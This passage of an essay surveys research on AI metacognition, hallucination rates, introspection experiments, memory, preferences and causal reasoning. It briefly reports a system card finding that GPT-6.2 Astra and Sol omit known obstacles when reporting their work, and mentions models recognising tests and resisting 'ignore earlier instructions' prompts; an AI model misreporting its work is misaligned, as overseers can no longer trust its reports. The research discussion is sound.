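| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% | October 2026 |

Of the questions GPT-6.2 Astra failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59% and either declined to answer or was partly right on the rest. The 59% is therefore a share of those questions only, not of all its answers.

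A model could achieve a rate of 0% by declining every question, so Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A guess with probability q of being right adds 2q − 1 points on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 48.

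The two published numbers are enough to work out roughly what each model did with a hundred questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 |

Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly, but Carbon was the safer source for a user who couldn't check the answers. Excluding partly right answers, about one in five of Opus 5.5's answers was false, compared with about one in fourteen of Carbon's. Argon guessed even less than Carbon, but its net score was no higher than 46, which implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

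All four are among the strongest models of their time, so differences in general ability are unlikely to explain a spread from 4% to 59%. The spread probably reflects how each developer trained its model to act when unsure. The rate measures that policy, not calibration. A model could accurately estimate that an answer has a 30% chance of being right and still give it, perhaps because its training rewarded attempts. GAUGE, the prize-winning benchmark from Eros Innovation, targets this step from recognising uncertainty to declining to answer.

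Hallucination rates have fallen a long way. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a positive net score, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 13 points and had a hallucination rate of 88%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a rate of 81%. The largest improvement among OpenAI's models was from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, according to figures Artificial Analysis (2026) published in September. GPT-6.2 Astra later had a rate of 59%, but Artificial Analysis changed the question set in October, so the rise does not prove that OpenAI's models got worse. The change is unlikely to explain much of the long-run fall, because it removed questions that models had largely mastered, and those barely affect a rate that counts only failures.

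Other organisations use "hallucination rate" for different quantities. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune that OpenAI at first gave a hallucination figure of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, less than a tenth of the 51% that Artificial Analysis found for the same model. The two figures almost certainly measure different things, and a hallucination rate means little unless one knows what it is a percentage of.

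BullshitBench tests whether models challenge the premise of questions that sound plausible but make no sense. One of its 100 questions asks how switching a company's code from tabs to spaces will affect customer retention. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 clearly challenged the premise about 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computation on each answer, only about 35%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026). This counts against the idea that more thinking automatically makes a model better at judging whether a question deserves an answer. Peter Gostev of the evaluation company Arena.ai thinks reasoning models often use the extra time to rationalise the nonsense. Anthropic's Claude models led the ranking, so even then the weakness was not common to all developers.

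### Predicting one's own behaviour

People know some things about themselves that an observer would have to work out. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models have a similar advantage. They trained a model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour and had it make the same predictions about the first. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, though the two should have done equally well if self-prediction relied only on what the records contain.

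When Binder and colleagues changed the first model's behaviour with further training, its predictions tracked the new behaviour. This makes it less likely that the model had only memorised facts about its earlier behaviour. The advantage appeared on simple tasks, but the method failed on more complex ones.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises an objection to this kind of comparison. Models trained on different data, or with different built-in tendencies, will have different quirks. A model's predictions about itself reflect the same quirks as its behavior, so they may be more accurate than another model's even if it doesn't examine itself. Similarly, a person might predict her identical twin's choices by asking what she would do herself, without introspecting into the twin's mind.

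A fairer test would compare the model with a nearly identical one. The paper applies this idea to grammar, where the probabilities a model assigns to sentences reflect its knowledge. Researchers can ask the model which sentences are acceptable and compare its replies with those probabilities. The replies predicted the model's own probabilities no better than would be expected if it had no special access to them. The paper also notes that models in the earlier work needed training before they showed strong signs of introspection, which leaves open whether the ability can arise without that training.

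Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave in particular ways, such as writing insecure code, using examples that never described the behaviour. When asked about themselves afterwards, the models could describe it, with statements such as "The code I write is insecure". Because the new training data contained no such description for the models to repeat, this is better evidence of self-knowledge than an ordinary self-report.

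A modest explanation is still possible. Training that pushes a model towards carelessness may push everything it writes in that direction, including what it writes about itself. Researchers could check by asking the same model about other programmers. If it calls their code insecure too, it has learned to describe code in general as insecure, and its statement about itself is true more or less by accident.

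For a system that works alone for hours or days, the most useful self-prediction is whether it will succeed. An examiner can ask for a probability before each job, let the system work, and compute a Brier score over many jobs. Long jobs fail more often than short ones, so a system could look well calibrated by estimating each job's length, without knowing anything about its own strengths. To be convincing, its forecasts have to be more accurate than a formula that uses length alone. The system should also lower its probability when the work starts to go wrong, which an examiner can check by asking again halfway through.

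### Changing an inner state and checking the report

Models answer fluently when asked what they are thinking, but their answers are almost useless as evidence because nobody knows the right answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this problem at Anthropic by putting a known "thought" into the model and then asking about it.

He sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's description of its inner state must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that a different state would have led to a different description. The state must influence the description internally, so a model that works out its state by reading its own earlier output doesn't qualify. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state, not merely translate the state into words. For example, if researchers stimulate a model so that it tends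 to produce the word "love" and then ask what it is thinking about, it may answer "love" without recognising that it is in that state.

The method, concept injection, works on activations, the numbers that a neural network computes at each of its layers as it processes text. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations at one layer after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words:

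v(dust) = activations(dust) − average activations(other words)

He then added a multiple of v to the activations at the same layer while the model answered a question about whether it detected an injected thought. If the multiplier is too low, the model detects nothing, and if it is too high, the model rambles about the concept or produces garbled text.

A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because a model that first writes "amphitheaters" and then remarks that this is odd could have learned about the injection by reading its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to detect a thought.

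These numbers make a "yes" from the model far more informative than a "no". Suppose half the trials contain an injection and every failure is a denial. A "yes" is then very probably correct, because false alarms are rare, but after a "no" there is still a 44% chance that something was injected. In one failed trial, the researchers injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything and then added that the ocean remained calm.

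Lindsey tested two more mundane explanations. Injection might make the model more likely to say yes to any question, so he injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the normal answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. The model might also claim a detection because doing so let it talk about the concept, so he changed the prompt to let it talk about any concept after saying no. The detection rate was 18% over 50 trials, about the same as before.

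Other results suggest that the ability is narrow. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of the 50 answers looked like introspection. Random patterns, which stand for no concept, also led the model to report an injection in nine of 100 trials, though only at much greater strength. The words it named then had no apparent connection with anything. The model seems to detect disturbances in general and guess at their content.

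Later work strengthens that interpretation. By November 2026, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cited at least eight other papers on the subject from that year. In one of them, Lederman and Mahowald conclude that emergent introspection in AI is "content-agnostic", meaning that a model detects an anomaly without detecting what it is about. In another, Fornasiere and colleagues find that models recognise random noise in their activations and the random switching-off of some activations, neither of which has any content to report.

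If detection is separate from identification, correct naming needs its own explanation. The model may detect a disturbance, answer yes, and then produce the injected word because the injection makes that word likely. The "yes" would then satisfy Lindsey's first three conditions, but this would not show that the model represented a thought about dust as such. Lindsey acknowledges that he did not directly demonstrate the fourth condition. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores detection separately from naming, and also tests whether a model can name the concept when forced to give one.

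Another experiment by Lindsey tested which words a model treats as its own. He inserted an irrelevant word, "bread", into the model's response as if the model had written it. When asked about the word in the next turn, the model called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's earlier processing, the model accepted the word as intended. The model was evidently using a trace of its earlier state, not just judging whether the word fitted the conversation. But Lindsey had planted that trace, so the model claimed an intention it had never formed. A self-report can therefore depend on a real inner state and still be wrong about where that state came from.

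Burnell and colleagues count control as part of metacognition, and Lindsey tested this as well. He asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and the pattern for that word grew stronger in their activations. When he told them not to think about the word, the pattern was weaker but still above its normal level, much as people still think about something they are told not to. Every model he tested showed this effect, including the less capable ones.

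Models varied more in their ability to detect injected thoughts. Opus 4 and 4.1, the newest and most capable models in the study, did best, but among the rest, performance was not closely related to capability. Models that had received only their initial training on text did no better than chance, so later training seems to matter a great deal. It is too early to conclude from one developer's models that introspection simply grows with intelligence.

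### Knowing one's situation

Situational awareness is what a system knows about its own circumstances: that it is an AI model, which version it is, when its training data ended, what it can access and what happens to its output. A correct answer about these may reveal little about whether the system can examine itself. Lindsey gives the example of a model that accurately calls itself a transformer-based language model because its developers trained it to, without having examined its own architecture.

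The remedy is again to change something and check whether the model's answer changes to match. An examiner can remove a search tool, tell the model that a program and not a person will read its reply, or run an old model long after its training ended and ask what year it probably is. When the search tool is removed, a model that recites stock facts will keep claiming it can search, while one that understands its situation will notice the change and alter its plan. Models can often recognise that they are being tested.

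### Chace's charge of imitation

Chace wrote in Forbes that machines "simulate caution verbally" but often misjudge their confidence and persist mechanically. He was right that the models of the time often misjudged their confidence. In the month his article appeared, the top model on the AA-Omniscience benchmark gave a wrong answer, instead of declining to answer, on 88% of the questions it did not answer correctly.

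A year later this was no longer true of every leading model. Gemini 4 Carbon was right about 93% of the time when it answered. If its refusals had been unrelated to what it knew, it would have known about 93% of the answers on the whole test, but the highest accuracy any model had reached was 68%. Carbon must therefore have declined mainly the questions it would have got wrong. Whether it also felt doubt is a separate question about consciousness. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 fit Chace's description better, since they still guessed wrongly on at least half of the questions they could not answer.

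His comparison with people is harder to assess because AA-Omniscience ranks models against one another and has no human baseline. It cannot show whether an educated adult would bluff more or less often than Carbon on the same 3,000 questions.

Chace also expects a metacognitive system to stop and reconsider when it finds a mistake, and to be honest about it. The evidence here is less favourable. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), found both models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Better calibration would not help in such cases, because the model already has the information its user needs.

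## Lasting memory, identity and self-chosen goals

A system can judge its present abilities well yet remember nothing from the day before. Several capabilities on Calum Chace's list depend on continuity from one day to the next. He wrote in Forbes that people have biographies, with commitments, regrets and promises to keep, and that this continuity shapes how they behave. He expects machines' "selves" to feel like costumes until machines build up histories they care about preserving.

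A continuing self counts as a capability because of what people do with it, although it sounds more like a fact about someone than an ability. Someone who promises on Monday to finish a report by Friday has to retain the promise, recall it when a more interesting job turns up, and give it enough weight to refuse that job. Learning from a mistake requires a record that changes what one does next time, and a project lasting several years requires many such records. An examiner can test whether past events change a system's later behaviour in the right way without deciding whether the system has a self in any deeper sense.

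### Where a model can keep information

| Store | How information gets in | How long it lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Software adds each message, document and search result to the text the model processes | Until the session ends or the window fills up | Recall gets worse as the window fills |
| External notes | The model or its harness saves text, then puts selected parts back into the context later | Until someone deletes it | Useless if nobody saved the right thing or the search misses it |
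| Weights | Training adjusts the model's internal numbers | Until later training overwrites it | New training can damage old knowledge |

Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy on Monday. The context window holds that sentence for the rest of the conversation, but a new conversation on Tuesday starts without it. With external notes, the model can avoid nuts on Tuesday if the software saved the allergy and retrieves it when the user asks for a cake recipe. Training the allergy into the weights would remove the need for retrieval, but it would also change the model for everyone else unless each user had a separate set of weights. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), developers update the weights of deployed models centrally every few weeks or months, not after each conversation.

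In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of 0 out of 10 for long-term memory storage, which covers what a model retains after a session ends. Four of the ten points are for linking new pieces of information, three for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for exact recall. Sample requests include formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week and summarising the ending of a novel draft from the day before. GPT-5 scored zero although ChatGPT, the product built on it, had offered a memory feature since April 2024.

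### Memory in the products of 2026

That first feature saved a fact mainly when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking ChatGPT to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Saved facts also went out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the replacement, which the company began to release in June 2026. A background process reads past chats, combines what it finds into an account of the user, and updates that account as time passes. After July, "You're going to Singapore" becomes "You went to Singapore". An early version had supplemented the saved facts since April 2025, but OpenAI had not considered it good enough to work without them.

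OpenAI tests whether the system carries useful facts forward, follows preferences and stays up to date. It says the new version recalls relevant facts better. These abilities cover much of what Hendrycks and colleagues ask for under personalisation and the recall of events. A synthesised account would less clearly help with exact recall, since a summary is meant to leave things out.

Compaction has the same limitation. When a long job is about to fill the context window, the harness replaces the history with a summary and the model continues from there. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, Anthropic, 2026) describes a research task in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to compare eight synthetic review documents on organisms used to study ageing. The documents totalled about 330,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Compaction reduced this material and the model's own work to a summary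 of about 2,800 tokens, and the model wrote its comparison without opening the documents again.

The summary contained all three central facts on a checklist, such as the median lifespan of a roundworm, but none of the three figures from appendix tables. The checklist was short, and the check only searched for strings such as "18" and "60", which could have appeared for other reasons. Still, the result is unsurprising, because whoever writes a summary has to guess which details will matter later. Anthropic's guide therefore combines compaction with notes the model saves for itself and with clearing, which deletes bulky search results that the model can request again.

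### Writing new knowledge into the weights

None of these methods changes the model itself. Continual learning, in the strict sense, means training a model on new material without destroying what it learned before. Neural networks are bad at this because the same weights store many different things, so changing them for one purpose disturbs the others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that brains seem to avoid it partly by dividing the work between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly in patterns that overlap little, and the neocortex, which changes gradually.

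In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured the forgetting. They invented facts, such as the existence of a metal called Zorvathine that melts when cooled below −10 °C, and trained the open model Qwen3 on twenty of them, one after another. They then asked questions that required the model to use a fact as well as repeat it, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading accepted only the answer that the vessel would melt, while lenient grading also accepted a restatement of the fact.

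When the researchers taught the model twenty facts one after another, repeating the same statement for each, it then answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen correctly, on strict grading. When they used 24 varied examples for each fact, it answered 46% correctly. To find the cause, they taught the model one fact and then ten more, varying the training method separately for the first fact and the later ones. Accuracy on the first fact was 8% or 9% when the later facts came as repeated statements and 44% to 48% when they came as varied examples. The training method for the first fact made no clear difference, so the later training caused the forgetting.

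Some of the forgotten facts were still partly stored in the model. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact it had learned by repetition, yet still rated a statement of that fact as more likely than it had before learning it. Typically, about 69% of the original increase remained. Better ways of retrieving stored knowledge might therefore recover some of what these models seem to lose.

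Practising old material alongside new material helps a model retain much more of the old material. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), this raised a model's retention of its first task after five later updates from 19% to 85%. But the model became worse at learning. In a sequence of six tasks, its score on a newly learned task fell from 0.76 to 0.38 in one run and from 0.82 to 0.45 in another. It also lost 13.7 points on HellaSwag, a common-sense test unrelated to the new tasks.

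### Are notes a substitute for learning?

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and predicted that nobody would solve it within the next few years. According to the publication Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed. In August 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

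The results published in the summer of 2026 do not look like that solution. But they come from small models (O'Neill and colleagues used models with four and eight billion weights), and leading developers may have better methods they have not described. Douglas's forecast is also hard to score, because someone content with good notes could say it came true.

Calling notes a "workaround" understates the case for them. When O'Neill and colleagues put the relevant fact into the prompt, the original model answered 91% of the questions correctly, compared with 46% from its weights after twenty updates. The 91% comes from lenient grading, but that probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because lenient and stricter grading differed by only three or four points after a single update with varied examples. But the researchers always supplied the right fact. A working assistant has to find it among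 thousands of notes, often when nothing in the conversation indicates that it is needed.

Notes also suit some kinds of learning better than others. An allergy or a deadline can be recorded in a sentence, but most of what an accountant learns from her first two hundred audits can't, because much of it is learning to notice when something looks wrong. A system with good notes could finish a weeks-long job without getting any better at that kind of work. To test for learning, an examiner could assign the system two hundred similar jobs and compare its rate of improvement with that of new employees.

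In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd takes a position between the two camps. He expected GPT-5.4 with a good harness to score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every dimension. He thought the models of early 2026 were still worse than almost all humans at learning from experience beyond about a week of context.

### Whose history it is

Even perfect memory would not settle what an AI's identity is. A developer runs the same model in many conversations at once, each with its own context and its own user's notes, and a promise made in one conversation has no effect on the others. If the developer keeps the notes when replacing the model, the new model inherits commitments that the old one made. A user's account may therefore have a more continuous history than any model does.

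The user also controls that history, for good privacy reasons. OpenAI lets people correct or delete what ChatGPT remembers about them and switch the feature off, though this does not delete their past chats. This control means the system cannot decide for itself to preserve its history, which Chace wants it to be able to do, and better technology alone would not change that. For most purposes, it is enough to require only that whatever takes over a job keeps the commitments that came with it, as human organisations already manage when staff leave.

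### Goals that nobody assigned

Chace says that machines look purposeful only when someone gives them a purpose. This claim is easier to test if we define volition by behaviour, as the extent to which a system sets goals without instruction, keeps them over time and resists distractions.

Ordinary training does little to encourage the first of these. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which an agent receives a goal and earns a reward of 1 for achieving it and 0 otherwise, so it has no reason to explore anything else. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik make the related complaint in a March 2026 paper that human engineers decide what a model learns and when, whereas a toddler decides what deserves attention and switches freely between watching and trying. They propose a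 control system that would make such choices for the machine.

Some models set their own goals when people let them. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six leading models a persistent memory and a way to message a human operator, and told them they could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and the output of each cycle fed into the next. In seven of the 18 runs the agent carried out projects, in four it ran experiments on itself, and in the other seven it philosophised about its own nature.

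One agent, based on OpenAI's o3, pursued a self-chosen goal for the whole run. It read about ant colonies, then invented an algorithm in which ants could also leave repellent trails, worked out when the algorithm would be stable, wrote a simulation it could not run, and found four bugs in the code by reasoning through it. An agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but instead began by rereading its notes about itself.

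The models' habits were fairly consistent. All the GPT-5 and o3 runs produced projects and all the Claude Opus 4.1 runs produced philosophy, although Grok 4 did something different each time. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect training data and design rather than real self-awareness. The consistency is also less impressive because he set the models to respond with little randomness. The prompt described the agents as "designed for continuous exploration" and told them to choose what to explore, so they chose their topics but not the goal of exploring. Nobody tried to distract them, so the experiment did not test whether they would have stuck to their goals under pressure.

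*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes agents with similar freedom, which write their own tasks in plain language but still take feedback from a user. They are less constrained than agents in the "pre-defined sandboxes" Chace describes. Discovering something useful would be a harder test of their curiosity than continuing to give themselves tasks.

### Do a model's preferences hold?

Keeping a goal requires preferences that don't change with every new prompt. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have them. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made the models choose. They then tried to assign each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model favours it, that would reproduce the choices. In their formula, every outcome x has an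 average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

P(model chooses x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

For instance, if the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The formula fitted larger models better. The largest also rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Fewer than 1% of the triples sampled formed such a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

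Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, dispute the idea of a single scale. They tested for a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, a single scale with random noise implies that it chooses A over C at least 80% of the time. Seven open models violated this condition significantly, even with the wording and order of the options held fixed. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but picked the old woman over the athlete by a wide margin.

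Chawla and colleagues propose that such a model contains several consistent orderings and switches between them from answer to answer. Assuming several orderings often predicts the model's choices better than assuming one, but this need not mean that the model has several sets of values. The same method gave the equivalent of nearly five orderings for OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two American cities has more people, even though only one order is correct, so inconsistent knowledge evidently produces the same pattern. All seven models tested were also much smaller than the leading systems, and larger models may be more consistent.

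Chace complains that machines' preferences are easy to steer. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) suggests that this depends on how a model was trained. It describes experiments that pushed models to reverse their answers to questions about values, either by attributing the opposite answer to some source or by telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and give that answer. Models that had ended up with similar preferences differed in how often they changed their answers. How well a model resisted depended largely on the preference it had acquired in the first stage of training after its initial training on text. A model's answer when asked once what it prefers is therefore weak evidence of whether it will keep that preference under pressure.

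A stable preference may also fail to motivate anything. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models and correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for an outcome the model ranked highly 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

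The models could have done better work, because simply telling them to try hard won 77% of comparisons. Their entries also got worse when winning would fund something harmful, so some outcomes did matter. One possible explanation for the main result is that the models treated the sponsor as fictional. Another is that choosing between two options is a separate skill from wanting one of them. Either way, coherent choices are not enough to show that a system will work towards what it chooses.

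### Taste in films

Chace thinks machines lack taste, which is a kind of stable preference. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight models to choose between films, 20,000 times each. All eight favoured films that critics admire over box-office successes that critics ignore, in 66% to 88% of direct comparisons. *Spirited Away* and *The Godfather* ranked near the top, and *The Angry Birds Movie* near the bottom.

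The rankings barely changed when the model was asked which film it prefers, likes more or finds closer to its taste, with correlations of about 0.85. They changed a great deal when it had to recommend a film to a general audience, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.31. These results are reasonably consistent, since a person who loves slow Bengali dramas might also recommend something else to a general audience.

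These preferences are stable enough to count against the claim that models have none. They are not obviously personal, though, because models from four companies share them and most match the judgments of critics and audiences. Chace also meant the taste that leads a writer to cut a good paragraph, which choosing between finished films doesn't test.

### Consciousness as a list item

Conscious experience comes first on Chace's list, but it is not among the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues or the ten faculties in Google DeepMind's taxonomy. Both inventories measure performance on tasks, and there is no agreed task that only a conscious system could do. Asking a system whether it is conscious helps little, because its answer may only imitate human self-reports.

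Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues propose looking at how a system works instead. In Szeider's summary, they identify properties that would indicate consciousness, including recurrent processing, in which later stages feed back into earlier ones, and global broadcasting, which makes information available throughout the system. An assessor can check a design for each property, so the result is a matter of degree.

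The approach assumes that the right kind of processing is enough for consciousness, so anyone who believes experience requires a living body will reject it. It also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, because Szeider's loop gave his agents a form of recurrence that the models inside them lacked. By his account, the philosopher David Chalmers thinks current language models are probably not conscious but that serious candidates may appear within a decade. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, warns of systems that merely seem conscious.

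Chace reports vigorous disagreement about whether superintelligence needs consciousness. Definitions based on performance, such as the one Hendrycks and colleagues use, do not require it. An opponent could reply that experience serves a function in people that nothing else can, so a machine without it would fall short somewhere. If so, the shortfall should appear in a test of some other ability. If there is no shortfall, the machine meets the definition without being conscious. Chace's remark that machine motivation is "engineered rather than lived" can be tested the same way. If lived motivation makes people persist where engineered motivation would fail, the difference should appear in a sufficiently long and dull project.

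## Causal discovery and the invention of new variables

Scientific research often takes years of dull work, much of it spent finding out what causes what. People also invent new variables, such as "stress", "spin" and "attachment", which make new predictions possible. Chace wrote in Forbes that machines are weak at both tasks.

Causal discovery means working out from observation and experiment which variables affect which. Researchers can test it by building a simulated world whose causal relationships they know. Inventing new variables is harder to test, because a test with a predetermined answer can only cover variables that its designers have already thought of.

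### Seeing and doing

Suppose a commuter's train tends to be late on days when she carries an umbrella. It rains on half of all days. Rain raises the chance that she carries an umbrella from 0.2 to 0.8 and the chance of a late train from 0.1 to 0.9, while umbrellas have no effect on trains. For 100 typical days, her diary would look like this:

| | Days | Late trains |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, umbrella | 40 | 36 |
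| Rain, no umbrella | 10 | 9 |
| Dry, umbrella | 10 | 1 |
| Dry, no umbrella | 40 | 4 |

The train is late on 37 of the 50 days with an umbrella and 13 of the 50 days without one. If X = 1 means that she carries the umbrella and Y means that the train is late, then:

P(Y | X = 1) = 0.74 and P(Y | X = 0) = 0.26

She now starts tossing a coin each morning to decide whether to take the umbrella. The coin toss is an intervention. It sets X from outside, written do(X), whereas the diary only recorded whatever value X happened to have. Rain now falls equally often on umbrella days and other days, so the difference disappears:

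P(Y | do(X = 1)) = P(Y | do(X = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

She could have reached the same conclusion from her diary by comparing rainy days only with other rainy days. On those, the train is late nine times in ten, with or without the umbrella. But this works only if she recorded the rain. If she left it out, three explanations fit the diary equally well, and another ten years of entries would not help her choose. Experiments would:

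| Explanation | Chance of a late train when a coin toss gives her the umbrella | Chance of an umbrella when a coin toss delays the train |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas delay trains | 0.74 | 0.5 |
| Late trains make her carry an umbrella | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| Something else causes both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Even if the diary includes the rain, more than one explanation fits it. Once she knows the weather, knowing about the umbrella doesn't help her predict whether the train will be late. She should expect this if rain affects both, but also if umbrellas caused rain and rain delayed trains. She rejects the second explanation because she knows umbrellas don't cause rain, which she did not learn from the diary.

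The commuter has recalled a causal fact, inferred causes from data and chosen an experiment. A model could do any one of these well and the others badly.

### Recalling causes and inferring them

In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 the names of pairs of real variables and asked which one causes the other. It was right 97% of the time, 13 percentage points better than earlier methods, which inferred causes from the variables' data. But the pairs included altitude and temperature, whose causal relationship can be learned by reading about mountains. Such knowledge can help scientists rule out implausible explanations, but it cannot reveal a cause that nobody has written about.

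Zhijing Jin and colleagues used letters instead of familiar variable names in their Corr2Cause benchmark, also from 2023. They told models which variables were correlated and which correlations disappeared after controlling for other variables, then asked whether a causal claim followed. The seventeen models they tested did little better than chance. Extra training helped, but the improvement largely vanished when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

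Models have since become much better at drawing conclusions from evidence that someone else has collected. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the direct causes of an outcome in simulated worlds. Every variable had a random string for a name, so the models could not rely on recalled knowledge. If A affects the outcome only through B, changing A still changes the outcome, so A looks like a direct cause until an experimenter holds B fixed. With data from experiments that held the other variables fixed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 worlds. With the same amount of data from experiments that let the other variables change, it succeeded in only nine. It was better at interpreting good evidence than at noticing when the evidence did not answer the question.

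*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compares more than 20 models with people on 11 tasks in which two separate causes can produce the same effect. When the effect has happened, learning that one cause was present makes the other less likely, because the first already explains the effect. People typically lower their estimate of the other cause too little. Most models did not share this error and followed the stated rules more closely, whereas people seemed to allow for hidden factors that nobody had mentioned. The models did better by the textbook standard, but people's habit of suspecting a missing factor is needed when the data leave out something relevant, as when a commuter's diary has no column for rain.

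### Choosing what to test

Psychologists have studied how people choose experiments with a toy called a blicket detector. Certain objects, the "blickets", make it light up. The learner has to find out which objects are blickets and whether any one of them is enough or all must be present together. With four objects, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of blickets and two possible rules, which makes 32 hypotheses. The information a test provides, in bits, depends on how many hypotheses it eliminates:

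information = log₂(hypotheses before the test / hypotheses after it)

Narrowing 32 hypotheses to one takes five bits of information. A machine that can only light up or stay dark gives at most one bit per test on average, so a very good experimenter needs about five tests.

GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, had language models play a text version of the blicket task. The models explored inefficiently and favoured the rule that any one blicket is enough, even when the evidence pointed to the other rule. Adults have the same bias and four-year-olds largely do not, so the models may have picked it up from text written by adults. Most models still made mistakes even when given a record of perfectly chosen tests. They did better when told to list several hypotheses, treat them as equally likely, and choose actions that would eliminate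 as many as possible.

A year later, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, compared six models with adults who could also choose their own tests. These are the shares that found both the right objects and the right rule:

| | All blickets needed | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
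| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

GPT-5, which is no longer a leading model, did better than the average adult on both rules. Samiei and colleagues stress that models still fall short of the top human performers on the harder rule, but they defined top performers as people with perfect accuracy, so no model could have scored higher. The number of tests is a fairer comparison. On the harder rule, GPT-5 averaged 10.4 tests when it succeeded, compared with 11.2 for adults and 8.5 for the top performers.

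In another condition of the experiment, adults proposed tests but saw the results of somebody else's. On the harder rule, only 12% of them identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who just watched and 69% of those who saw the results of their own tests. Choosing a test evidently helps only if the result bears on the question the learner had in mind.

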